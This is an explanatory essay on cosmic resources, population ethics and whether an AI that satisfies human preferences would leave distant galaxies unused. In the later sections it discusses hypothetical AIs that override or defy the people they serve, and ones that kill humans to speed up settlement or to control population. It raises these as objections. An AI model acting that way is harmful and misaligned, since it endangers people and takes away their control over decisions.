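# Human preferences that are silent about astronomical resources, and what an AI satisfying them would do

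## Cosmic resources and the ways a preference can be silent

People have detailed preferences about their health, their families and how they spend an evening, but hardly anyone has a preference about what should happen to a galaxy ten billion light years away. This gap has made no practical difference so far, because nobody could do anything about such a galaxy. It could matter if somebody builds a preference-satisfying AI, meaning a very capable AI whose objective is to bring about what people prefer. Such an AI might be able to send machines to other galaxies while its objective contained next to nothing about what the machines should do there.

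The problem belongs partly to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act on human aims, and partly to population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. Writers on the subject use the term "cosmic endowment" for all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

### How much is in reach

The endowment is huge but, on the standard picture of the universe, finite. The expansion of space is speeding up, and most of the galaxies that telescopes can see are already too far away for a light signal sent today ever to reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculated that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach anything that is now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe. At 0.0009 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year, it holds about 17.5 billion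 galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. Those galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, whose combined light would come to roughly 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, compared with the 1.2 × 10¹³ watts or so that humanity currently uses.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, uses a figure of 20 billion galaxies, but the forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives about 4 billion. The post's footnote leads back to *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far self-copying probes could travel.

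Ord's figure is about four times the 4 billion because the two estimates assume different speeds and count galaxies differently. Ord's figure is for light, while the 4 billion is for probes launched at 99% of light speed. A probe that held a steady 99% would lose just 3% of the volume, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them, so they get no further than 13.3 billion light years. A sphere of that radius has a little over half the volume of Ord's. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only "bright" galaxies, about 170 billion in the observable universe, where Ord's density gives 400 billion.

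| Launch speed | Furthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies in reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 16.5 | about 20 billion | Ord |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |

The resources needed to reach other galaxies look like less of an obstacle than one might expect. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, automated factories take the planet Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes at 80% of light speed towards every galaxy they could reach, each carrying a 30-gram machine able to build copies of itself. Nobody knows how to make such a machine, and Armstrong and Sandberg claim only that known physics allows it. There is also little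 hurry. By Ord's reckoning, each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach for good, or one part in five billion of the total. A million years of delay would put 0.02% out of reach, and a billion years about 20%.

All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant, but it may not. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which is mapping tens of millions of galaxies, has produced hints that dark energy is weakening. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy in the DESI Era*, put the signal at 2.8 to 3.8 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data are added, and call it "not yet conclusive". Cosmologists disagree sharply about it. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes one who is very convinced and another who is more than 99.99% sure that the survey team has misread its data. If dark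 energy weakens only somewhat and the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord's picture still roughly holds. If the acceleration stops for good, the fixed limit on reachable galaxies disappears, and in the more remote case of a collapse, the whole endowment lasts only a finite time. The exact count matters less for the question about preferences, because a hundred million galaxies are about as far outside anyone's ordinary wishes as twenty billion.

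### What it means to satisfy a preference

The word "preference" can mean three things. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from their choices. Idealised preferences are what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and had more time to reflect. Each is hard to apply to distant galaxies. People can answer a survey question about galaxies, but they may be forming their opinion as they answer. Nobody has ever chosen between two fates for a galaxy, so behaviour offers no direct evidence. Idealised preferences might be detailed and definite, but no one currently knows what they are.

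Much of the technical work on alignment rests on a particular picture of preferences, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, named preferentism. They break it into four theses:

- Human behaviour comes close to maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility function (a rule giving each outcome a number) can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability, and designers should hold AI systems to the same standard.
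- An AI serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their preferences taken together.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a cluster of four views, not a single theory, but find that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

The utility function is where silence gets lost. Any two numbers stand in some order or are equal, so a person represented by numbers has, by construction, a ranking of everything. The usual way of inferring the numbers from choices is a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

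P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. If somebody picks each of two options half the time, the formula assigns the options equal utility for any β above zero. This is right if the person regards them as equally good, but wrong if the person has no way of comparing them, because the formula cannot represent options as incomparable.

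Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this assumption of completeness among the faults of the preferentist view. They also argue that preferences are not fundamental, because people construct them from reasons and values, often on the spot. They point to mathematical tools that allow incomplete preferences, such as utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers. Their larger proposal is to replace preferences as the target for AI systems with standards that suit each system's social role and that the people affected have agreed to. An AI held to the standards of a good assistant would presumably have no right to decide what happens to galaxies, so someone would still have to settle who does have that right.

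Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) continued the criticism in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four much-cited papers, gathered 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and annotated 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Most of the 94 contain no definition of values and use preferences in their place. This is decent evidence of a habit in the influential literature up to 2024, though the researchers built their own scoring rubric and were already critical of the field when they began. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a different worry, which would remain even if engineers measured preferences perfectly. They think the future could fall far short of what it might have been even if everyone gets most of what they want for themselves. Most people today do not find it intuitive that a society would be better for having more people in it, so people in a civilisation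 that stayed small might never notice anything missing.

### Four things that get called silence

People's preferences can be silent about the cosmos in several ways, which have different implications. The notation A ≽ B means that a person regards A as at least as good as B. A person who is *indifferent* accepts both A ≽ B and B ≽ A, and so regards the options as equally good. A person with *incomplete preferences* accepts neither, and so doesn't regard either option as better or the two as equally good.

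*Scope insensitivity* is a tendency to value a good or a harm nearly the same however many people or things it affects. Surveys about charitable causes have often found it. A scope-insensitive person may well prefer a galaxy full of happy people to an empty one, but values a billion such galaxies hardly more than one. Strictly speaking, this person's preferences are not silent, because they still rank the outcomes, though they respond very little to number.

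Finally, there are *questions never considered*, on which the person has no view. This is probably the most common case with galaxies. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the person may construct one from whatever comes to mind, and might have answered differently if the question had been worded another way.

Indifference and incompleteness are the easiest to confuse, because from the outside both look like a shrug. A small thought experiment separates them. Take three options for one distant galaxy:

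- **Empty:** nobody ever settles it.
- **Full:** ten billion happy people live there.
- **Full-plus:** the same ten billion people live there, and each gets one extra good year of life.

Neither Ana nor Ben has a preference between Empty and Full. Both prefer Full-plus to Full, because the same people are slightly better off in it. How does each of them compare Empty with Full-plus?

If Ana is indifferent, Full is exactly as good as Empty. Full-plus is better than Full, so it is also better than Empty. One extra year is enough to break a true tie, and even one extra day would be.

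Ben's preferences are incomplete, so he may still have no preference between Full-plus and Empty. Perhaps he cares about both untouched nature and happy lives but has no rate for trading one against the other, and an extra year for each settler doesn't give him one. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they use it to show that "neither is better" need not mean "they are equal". The Boltzmann formula doesn't allow for this possibility. After the first comparison it gives Ana and Ben the same utilities, so it predicts that Ben, like Ana, will lean towards Full-plus over Empty.

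The test works only if the person prefers Full-plus to Full, because someone who is indifferent between those two as well may not have noticed the improvement. It also doesn't detect scope insensitivity. To do that, one has to vary the number of galaxies and see whether the answer changes. If the answers change with the wording of the question, the person most likely had no settled preference.

A well-known moral position, the *person-affecting view*, seems to need Ben's pattern of answers. On this view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. Someone who holds it might naturally say that filling the galaxy is neutral. But if "neutral" means "exactly as good as leaving it empty", Ana's reasoning applies, and creating the slightly happier people becomes an improvement, which the view is meant to deny.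 Its defenders therefore do better to answer as Ben does. The *total view*, by contrast, ranks populations by their sum of wellbeing, so adding happy lives improves the world and Full is better than Empty.

### How much a preference asks for

Even people who have a ranking can differ enormously in how much of the cosmos would satisfy them. Under a *linear preference*, twice the resources, equally well used, are twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill define "twice as good" through gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. So someone with a linear preference who counts zero galaxies as worth nothing would value a guaranteed thousand well-used galaxies the same as a coin toss for two thousand or none. The total view leads to a linear preference, provided that each additional galaxy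 can support as much wellbeing as the last.

A *satiable preference* is one that a small share of the cosmic endowment can almost fully satisfy. For example, suppose n galaxies have a value of n/(n + 1). The first galaxy then provides half of all possible value, and 99 galaxies provide 99%. Under a linear preference, 99 galaxies out of 20 billion would provide about one two-hundred-millionth of the possible value.

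Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future they call common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion people live in it, all within the solar system. They are free and wonderfully happy, and war and environmental destruction are behind them. Many people would call that about as good as things could get, but on a linear view it achieves a negligible fraction of the possible value. Their framework covers only moral views that can compare any two futures. They acknowledge that some views cannot, and leave those aside, so their argument doesn't really cover Ben.

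If human preferences barely cover the reachable universe, an AI that satisfies them might leave most galaxies unused or use them arbitrarily, and it is disputed whether either would be a loss. One view is that satisfying present preferences would waste almost everything, because the good lives those galaxies could have supported count in full. A second is that unused galaxies are no loss, because their emptiness harms nobody. A third is that people should reflect before deciding, so that their idealised preferences settle the matter rather than their present ones. A fourth is that the cosmos should be divided between modest and ambitious aims, because people with satiable preferences need only a sliver of it and could leave the rest to people whose preferences are linear in resources.

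## The view that satisfying present preferences would waste almost everything

The case for counting unused galaxies as a loss goes back largely to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which is about delay rather than preferences. Stars are already burning through fuel that an advanced civilisation could have used to support people with good lives. So every year before such a civilisation arrives is a loss, which Bostrom tried to count in lives.

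### Counting the lives

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, because the further out one goes, the likelier it is that some other civilisation will have got there first. He put the number of stars in it at 10¹³. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If a computer can run a mind that has experiences like ours, the supercluster could support this many minds at once:

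10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

Allow each of them about a hundred years, and every century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives per second. (Dividing by the three billion seconds in a century gives something nearer 3 × 10²⁸, but nothing hangs on the difference.)

Not everybody believes that a simulated mind would have experiences, so Bostrom also calculated the loss for biological humans. He assumed that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than now live on Earth. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives.

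The shakiest of these numbers is probably the 10⁴² operations per second, which Bostrom took from an unpublished manuscript on computers built around stars. Nobody has built anything remotely like such a computer, but the figure doesn't obviously exceed what physics allows. For a star as bright as the Sun, it leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, roughly a hundred thousand times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Bostrom argues that the exact figures don't matter so long as they are huge, and this seems right. Even if the digital estimate is a million times too high, the loss is still 10³² lives per century.

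He later estimated that the whole cosmic endowment could support at least 10⁸⁵ operations in total, enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*.

The 2003 figures are rates, so they understate what is at stake if nobody ever uses the galaxies. Even on the biological estimate, leaving the Virgo Supercluster unused for ten million centuries would forgo 10³⁰ lives, if its stars kept shining as they do now. But a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of what is available. Ord put the share of galaxies slipping out of reach at one part in five billion per year. The same delay can look appalling when measured in lives, and this discrepancy causes trouble later in the argument.

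### What the argument assumes

Bostrom acknowledges three assumptions. The first is that the extra lives would be worth living. He considers this a weak assumption, since most people think typical lives today are worth living and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could presumably do at least as well. The second is that each life counts in full however many other happy people there are, which is what he means by calling a theory of value "aggregative". The third is that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later, although he thinks the conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future.

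He also assumes that failing to create a happy person loses something of value. He makes this premise explicit only later in the paper, when he drops it to work out what follows for someone with a person-affecting view. His advice for that person is different.

Bostrom says that the argument works equally well if a good life consists of meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty rather than pleasure. He also allows that some goods may not grow in step with population. Diversity, for example, might increase more and more slowly as a civilisation grows. The conclusion still holds, he says, if "at least some significant component of the good is sufficiently aggregative".

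How demanding this requirement is depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". Suppose the value of a future has two parts. Diversity is worth up to 99 points, and a single galaxy is enough to earn all of them. Wellbeing is worth one point per galaxy. A civilisation that fills one galaxy gets 100 points, 99 of them from diversity, so wellbeing looks like a minor consideration. But a civilisation that fills 20 billion galaxies gets 20,000,000,099 points, almost all of them from wellbeing, and the single-galaxy civilisation achieves only about one part in 200 million of that total.

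Now suppose that wellbeing can never contribute more than ten points, however many galaxies people fill. The single galaxy then has 100 of a possible 109 points, and hardly anyone would call that shortfall astronomical. So for almost everything to be wasted, part of the good has to keep growing as people fill more galaxies, until they have filled all or nearly all of them. Whether anything valuable does this is a separate dispute.

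### An AI that gives people what they want

Bostrom's paper discusses two ways a civilisation could lose the stars' energy. It might reach the stars late, or a catastrophe might prevent it from reaching them at all. A preference-satisfying AI would add a third way. It might cure diseases, end poverty and give everybody now alive more or less the life they want. It could also send probes to other galaxies, but nobody's preferences would give it much reason to. On Bostrom's premises, the loss would then continue for as long as the stars shine, even though the AI had fully met the standard its designers chose.

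People's concern for their descendants may not be enough to protect people in the distant future. In a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, writes that aligning AI with human preferences can produce concern for future people if present people care about them or have a stake in how they fare. He expects these considerations to weaken as the future people become more distant. He would therefore rather base their protection on the idea that they have value themselves and deserve consideration in the design of powerful technologies.

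Gabriel writes about how future people will fare, not about whether there should be more of them. The possible inhabitants of a distant galaxy are in a weaker position than those future people, because their existence depends on what the AI does. Many people care about their great-grandchildren, but presumably far fewer care about strangers who will exist only if somebody decides to create them.

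The people living in a small future might not object to it either. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times more than their common-sense utopia, which stays within the solar system. But if expanding wouldn't make the existing inhabitants better off, they have no particular reason to want it, and it may never happen. A civilisation could even design its own preferences, or its children's, so that everyone was highly satisfied with what they had.

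Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with past moral catastrophes, such as slavery and the subjugation of women, whose wrongness wasn't always obvious at the time, even to the victims. The comparison helps explain how a decent society could be making an enormous mistake. It is also rather strained, because slavery had victims who could suffer, resist and eventually testify. Nobody in common-sense utopia is worse off because it is small, and the only people who could have gained from a bigger one never exist. This difference is decisive for someone who thinks a wrong needs a victim, but on the total view it doesn't make the loss any smaller and only explains why nobody complains.

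People could spread beyond the solar system and still fall far short. On a linear view, an ideal society spread across the entire Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible, assuming that the other galaxies would otherwise go to no especially good use. Even filling all the galaxies might not be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than almost all the others, much as a few experiences in a life can stand out from the rest. An AI that filled every galaxy with something people mildly liked might therefore waste nearly as much as one that stayed in the solar system.

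### Cosmic NIMBYs

The discussion so far has assumed that present people have no opinion about the size of the future, but they might want a small one. A NIMBY (from "not in my back yard") is a resident who opposes new housing nearby for fear that it will bring noise and crowds. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, an online essay, extends the idea to cosmic NIMBYs, who try to bring about a future with fewer people because they expect existing people, themselves included, to be better off in a less crowded universe.

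The analogy is mostly about power. In a housing dispute, the residents have votes and know one another, while the people who would have moved in are scattered and may not know they have lost anything. But developers want to build and buyers want to move, and politicians sometimes listen to them. In the cosmic case, neither the builders nor the buyers exist yet, so an AI that consulted everybody's preferences would consult only people alive now, who correspond to the residents.

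The essay suggests that people could feel crowded even with twenty billion galaxies available, for example if too many of them wanted a private planet. It also points to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*, an awkward consequence of the total view. On that view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of extremely happy people. Most people recoil from this, and the essay suggests they do so partly because they picture themselves among the extremely happy people, about to lose what they have. If so, some of the resistance to a large future is self-interest that feels like a moral principle.

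Material interests alone don't explain very well why satisfying present preferences would waste almost everything. One reader of the essay replied that the Milky Way has enough stars to give every living person a solar system, and that most other galaxies are too far away to be useful for selfish purposes. Present people could therefore have more than they could ever use while nearly all the reachable universe went to creating happy lives. The reader thought people's tastes might prevent this. People may prefer a clean, untouched universe to one packed with joy, or they may feel uneasy about owning a solar system while everyone else has much less. The essay's author agreed that taste might matter more than material interests.

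A preference-satisfying AI would have to give weight to a wish to keep the galaxies pristine, because that wish is a definite instruction rather than silence. If most people had no preference about distant galaxies, the few who do care about them could get their way, but a widespread wish to leave the galaxies empty would prevent that.

The essay offers an analogy but no data about what people prefer, and it describes its conclusions as not very robust. It also gives reasons why cosmic NIMBYs might lose. Large populations produce more art and faster science. Digital people might choose to have tastes that take few resources to satisfy. And if even a small group kept having more children than everyone else, its descendants would eventually make up most of the population. The last reason holds only if nobody locks in a limit first, and a powerful AI acting for the first generation might well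 be able to do so.

### Barnett's argument, and the replies

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has drawn a general conclusion from people's lack of interest in such things. He argues that getting AI to do what people want doesn't by itself bring about a morally good future.

Barnett argues that, to a first approximation, an AI that serves people makes them richer, so the way they spend money now is a guide to how they would use that wealth. In 2019, gifts and charity made up 3.1% of US household spending, and most of the rest went on housing, transport and other things for the household itself. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but Barnett sees no clear sign that they are more altruistic. He expects them to settle other galaxies for the return on their investment rather than out of a duty to fill the universe with happy beings. He also doesn't think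 companies will change this by building AIs devoted to everyone's good, because customers want AIs that work for them.

In Barnett's future, unlike Bostrom's empty one, people use the galaxies, though mostly for themselves. But astronomical waste includes using resources badly, and on the total view, using the galaxies this way could be almost as wasteful as leaving them alone.

The spending figure is weak evidence. It covers one country in one year, and Barnett says it isn't a full measure of anyone's altruism. It is also less pessimistic than it may seem, since devoting 3.1% of the reachable galaxies to good causes would mean about 620 million galaxies, compared with one in the Milky Way example. But very little present-day charity aims at creating additional happy people, so we can't tell how much of the 3.1% would go to anything that matters on the total view.

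Some commenters thought that selfish wants would run out. Once everyone is extremely rich, they argued, most of the remaining resources will go to moral aims that can absorb any amount. Barnett replied that this is unclear, since centuries of economic growth haven't obviously satisfied anyone's selfish wants yet.

Barnett then argued that if the humans who control AI would mostly serve themselves, an advocate of the total view has no clear reason to prefer a future run by those humans to one run by AIs with their own aims. Those AIs might be conscious, and some of them might care about creating happy minds. He concluded that work on alignment could be roughly neutral on the total view, though he thinks it is clearly good for people alive now.

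Ryan Greenblatt replied that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. He expects nearly all value to come from people who deliberately create it, and hardly any to be a by-product of economic activity. Some people will reflect on their values for a long time, with much better advice than anyone can get now. Many of the richest people already put large parts of their fortunes into what they describe as altruism. Even a minority of such people could matter a great deal, particularly if others sold them unwanted computing power cheaply.

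Barnett answered that a happy experience is worth the same whether somebody produced it out of altruism or for their own enjoyment. That is fair, but Greenblatt's reply was about how many such experiences there would be, and Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds supports that reply. If ten billion people divided twenty billion galaxies among themselves purely for their own use, each would own two galaxies, and only ten billion people would be enjoying themselves. Selfish use could produce comparable value only if one person's life could keep getting better almost without limit as their resources grew.

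Another critic answered with a toy model. Suppose a million sets of values fit with human moral concepts, humans hold a thousand of them, and yours is one of the thousand. An AI that weighs human values equally gives yours a weight of one in a thousand, while an AI whose values are drawn at random from the million gives yours one in a million on average. The critic concluded that you should want the AI that shares human values. Barnett objected that the same reasoning would make the next generation of humans a threat, because their values will also differ from ours. He added that "create many good experiences" is a simple enough idea for other kinds of minds to arrive at. The critic expected to have far more in common with future humans than with an AI whose values were drawn at random.

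The critics are probably right about how the two kinds of AI compare, but that doesn't refute Barnett's more modest claim. Even in the toy model, the AI that serves humanity gives your values a weight of only one in a thousand. Greenblatt's hopes likewise depend on what some people will come to want and manage to buy, and human control guarantees neither. Human control may well be better than the alternative and still not be enough to ensure that the cosmos is used well.

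*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, also argues against equating human preferences with good outcomes, but on the grounds that preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, even when they are coherent. It proposes that AI should aim for competence while staying accurate, honest and lawful. An AI could meet all of those standards and still leave every other galaxy unused.

### Would such an AI sacrifice the people it serves?

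For someone who accepts this view, the natural remedy is to build an AI that cares about the lost lives directly, whether or not people want them. The main objection is that such an AI could endanger everyone alive. On the biological estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives, so a delay of less than a millisecond loses as many as there are people on Earth. An AI that only added up lives would therefore have reason to dismantle the Earth and kill everyone on it if this brought settlement forward by a millisecond and changed nothing else.

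The worry about sacrificing present people for future ones is older than AI. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, which criticises the view that effects on the far future should dominate present choices, opens with Karl Popper's warning that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". Part of Popper's reason was that the promised happiness may never arrive. A sufficiently capable AI would weaken that reason because it might deliver that happiness, so anyone who still objects to the sacrifice needs a reason that holds even if the AI succeeds.

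Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed because of the risk of never settling the galaxies at all. Once that risk was gone, his figures would again be a reason to hurry.

The conflict between satisfying present preferences and using astronomical resources may seem too small to worry about. Armstrong and Sandberg's design for launching probes to other galaxies uses up Mercury, where nobody lives, and sparing the Earth would mean giving up only a negligible fraction of the resources within reach. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that kills everyone as it turns the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and let the AI convert the rest, and he says this is compatible with placing great weight on morality.

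Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, thinks this is too lenient on Bostrom. The two plans differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. Reserving the Milky Way for humans might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the standard of total happiness, that would be far worse than every other immoral act on Earth combined. Haggstrom suggests that pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for keeping the Milky Way, but argues that anyone who adds up value, as the argument requires, can't treat a colossal loss as small because it is a small fraction of the total.

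A better defence separates what is good from what anybody may do to bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a moral view can rank every outcome by its value without always recommending the best one. Somebody could therefore fully accept Bostrom's estimate of the loss and still hold that killing people to prevent it is forbidden, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five with the organs. This answers the objection to the view, but it gives less reassurance about the AI. Gabriel warns that it may be hard to guarantee that a system respects rights when its learning and decisions revolve around maximising a quantity, and here the system would be rewarded for almost any violation.

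An AI that serves present preferences avoids sacrificing people for the sake of distant galaxies, because hardly anyone wants to die for them. But the priority it gives to people's wishes, which protects them, also allows the galaxies to go to waste. A designer who removes that priority so that the galaxies get used can't assume that people will still be protected.

Overriding people is a less serious charge than killing them, and whether it applies depends on what they want. If they have no preference about a galaxy, an AI that fills it with happy people overrides nobody, provided that it takes nothing they need. It would still be acting on a contested theory about population, and Gabriel would ask who had the right to choose that theory for everyone else. If most people positively want the galaxies left alone, the AI must either defy the people it serves or accept what would be an immense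 loss on Bostrom's premises. Someone who holds those premises and believes that people should decide for themselves can only try to change their minds.

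## The view that unused galaxies are no loss

Bostrom's figures count people who could exist but never will, and many philosophers think those people shouldn't be counted. The philosopher Jan Narveson stated this position in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." If he was right, an AI that ended disease and poverty on Earth and left every other galaxy unused would have wasted nothing.

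Someone could reach much the same conclusion without accepting or rejecting Narveson's sentence. Perhaps an AI built to serve people shouldn't fill the universe for the sake of something they don't value. Or perhaps people who have health, company, freedom and safety can't use much more than one solar system. Each argument could succeed even if the others failed, though they don't all support exactly the same conclusion.

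### Nobody is wronged by not being created

Narveson's thought appeals even to its opponents. Broome (2005), who named it the intuition of neutrality, considers it our commonest intuition and admits to sharing it, though he has argued against it for years. Public policy seems to take it for granted. Officials deciding how much to spend on safer roads count the people they expect to save. They ignore the descendants those people will have, whose wellbeing would add up to far more. (How widely the public shares the intuition is less clear. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, disputes an experiment in which nearly three-quarters of participants reportedly saw a reason to create a happy person.)

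The usual explanation is that leaving a galaxy unused harms no one, because people who never exist aren't worse off than they might have been. Narveson, in *Population and Having Children Now*, argues that parents don't confer life on a child, because before the child exists there is no one to confer it on.

The explanation so far would also imply that there is no reason against creating a child whose life would be nothing but pain, since that child doesn't exist beforehand either. Yet nearly everyone thinks creating that child would be wrong. Defenders of the person-affecting view therefore need an asymmetry, with a reason against creating miserable people and no matching reason to create happy ones. Frick tries to supply one in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014) and, in a shorter version, in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020).

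Frick compares having children to making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. He thinks wellbeing gives us reasons of the same conditional kind. If you create someone, you have a reason to make sure that their life is worth living. You break this condition only by creating someone whose life isn't worth living, so an empty galaxy meets it just as well as a galaxy full of people who live well.

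*Against Conditional Beneficence*, an online essay, calls Frick's defence of the asymmetry the most highly regarded one but says he conflates two distinctions. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise the defence in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find it more plausible than earlier attempts.

The comparison with promises makes the asymmetry easier to understand, but it comes close to assuming the answer. Keeping a promise matters only because somebody made it. Wellbeing might be like that, or it might be more like music, which seems worth making even if nobody was waiting for it.

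In *Adding happy people*, Pummer imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on several lush planets without making anyone worse off. He thinks it would be wrong not to press it. He argues that if adding suffering is bad wherever it occurs, then adding happiness is good wherever it occurs. He concludes that we have about as much reason to fill the galaxy with trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein argues that we would have a reason to take a series of steps whose only result was a happy person, and therefore a reason to create one directly. Frick says he has no decisive argument against people who think this way, and they don't seem to have one against him.

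The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026) in *Utilitarianism*, claims that the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, shared Narveson's view. They supported limiting population, and they counted the people alive and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. Quiggin blames the change on Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in 1874 that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. Quiggin complains that Sidgwick hardly argued for this.

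That may be good history, but it doesn't show that Sidgwick was wrong, and a commenter, Chris Bertram, pointed out a problem in Quiggin's argument. Which children are born depends on what people decide, since conceiving a little later produces a different child, so there is no clear line between "the children who would actually be born" and hypothetical ones. Philosophers call the resulting puzzles the non-identity problem. Quiggin answered with the example of a couple deciding whether to have another child. He said they should ask whether the family would be happier with the child or without. If they have the child, its happiness counts equally with everyone else's, and if they don't, there is no child to consider.

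How sensible this is depends largely on what "happier" means. Suppose that two parents each have a wellbeing of 10, and that a child would have 8 and leave theirs unchanged. The child raises the family's total from 20 to 28, so if the total is what matters, Sidgwick was right after all. The average falls from 10 to about 9.3, so a test based on averages would count against having the child. Quiggin notes that economists usually compare populations by their averages, which would let him avoid Sidgwick's conclusion. But leaving galaxies empty would still be a loss if an AI could fill them with people happier than we are, because that would raise the average.

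Contractualism might give the view a firmer basis. Contractualists hold that an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, argues that contractualists can object to extinction because it would cause existing people pain, death or psychological trauma, but not because it would prevent millions of births or end civilisation. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism rules out the claims of merely possible people, so anyone who wants to exclude those claims needs a further argument.

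Even if contractualists counted the complaints of possible people, they wouldn't have to add them up. Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so a hundred headaches can't outweigh one death. Curran leaves possible people aside, but if the same rule applied to them, Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives couldn't outweigh the complaints of everyone now alive by number alone. The rule wouldn't show that the galaxies may stay empty, though. Someone with a complaint about never existing has lost a whole life, and if letting that person exist would burden nobody, that single complaint is enough to win.

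Narveson now accepts that the existence of people leading good lives is good, and even a reason to create them, but he denies that anyone has a duty to do so. On this view, leaving the galaxies unused wrongs nobody, but it could still be a loss. Frick goes further and denies that additional happy lives make the world better.

Frick does want humanity to survive for as long as possible, because he thinks it is valuable in its own right, as a language or a species might be. The philosopher James Lenman had objected that if having more white rhinos at one time isn't better, having more generations of them shouldn't be better either. Frick replies that people who cherish something want it to continue, which is different from wanting as much of it as possible. We may hope an Aboriginal culture survives without wishing it had a trillion members, and for Frick one lasting civilisation would likewise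 be enough.

### What an AI may do on people's behalf

Even if Pummer is right that happy lives in distant galaxies would be a good thing, an AI that works for people who don't care about those galaxies might have no right to create those lives. A financial adviser who admires a charity has no right to give it her clients' savings. The comparison is imperfect because the galaxies aren't anybody's savings, but the AI would be using power that people had given it for other purposes.

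Narveson offers a fitting principle, which separates moral demands that society may enforce from those it may only encourage through praise and blame. People who like a philosopher's "calculated best state of mankind" may live by it, but nobody may force it on people who don't. He guesses that about 99% of them decide whether to have children for reasons of their own.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates how much a designer could decide for everyone else. It considers a very powerful AI that can redistribute consumption and control the size of the population. If the AI maximised total wellbeing, it would create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living, whereas if it maximised average wellbeing, it would aim for a small population and might achieve this by anything from birth control to killing. In a more general version of the model, one number between 0 and 1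 sets how much population size matters. It is hard to see why an engineer should choose that number for the entire reachable universe.

An AI couldn't justify ignoring existing people's wishes by creating people who approve. Trillions of happy settlers would presumably be glad it had ignored those wishes, but an AI that could design its settlers could get approval for nearly anything.

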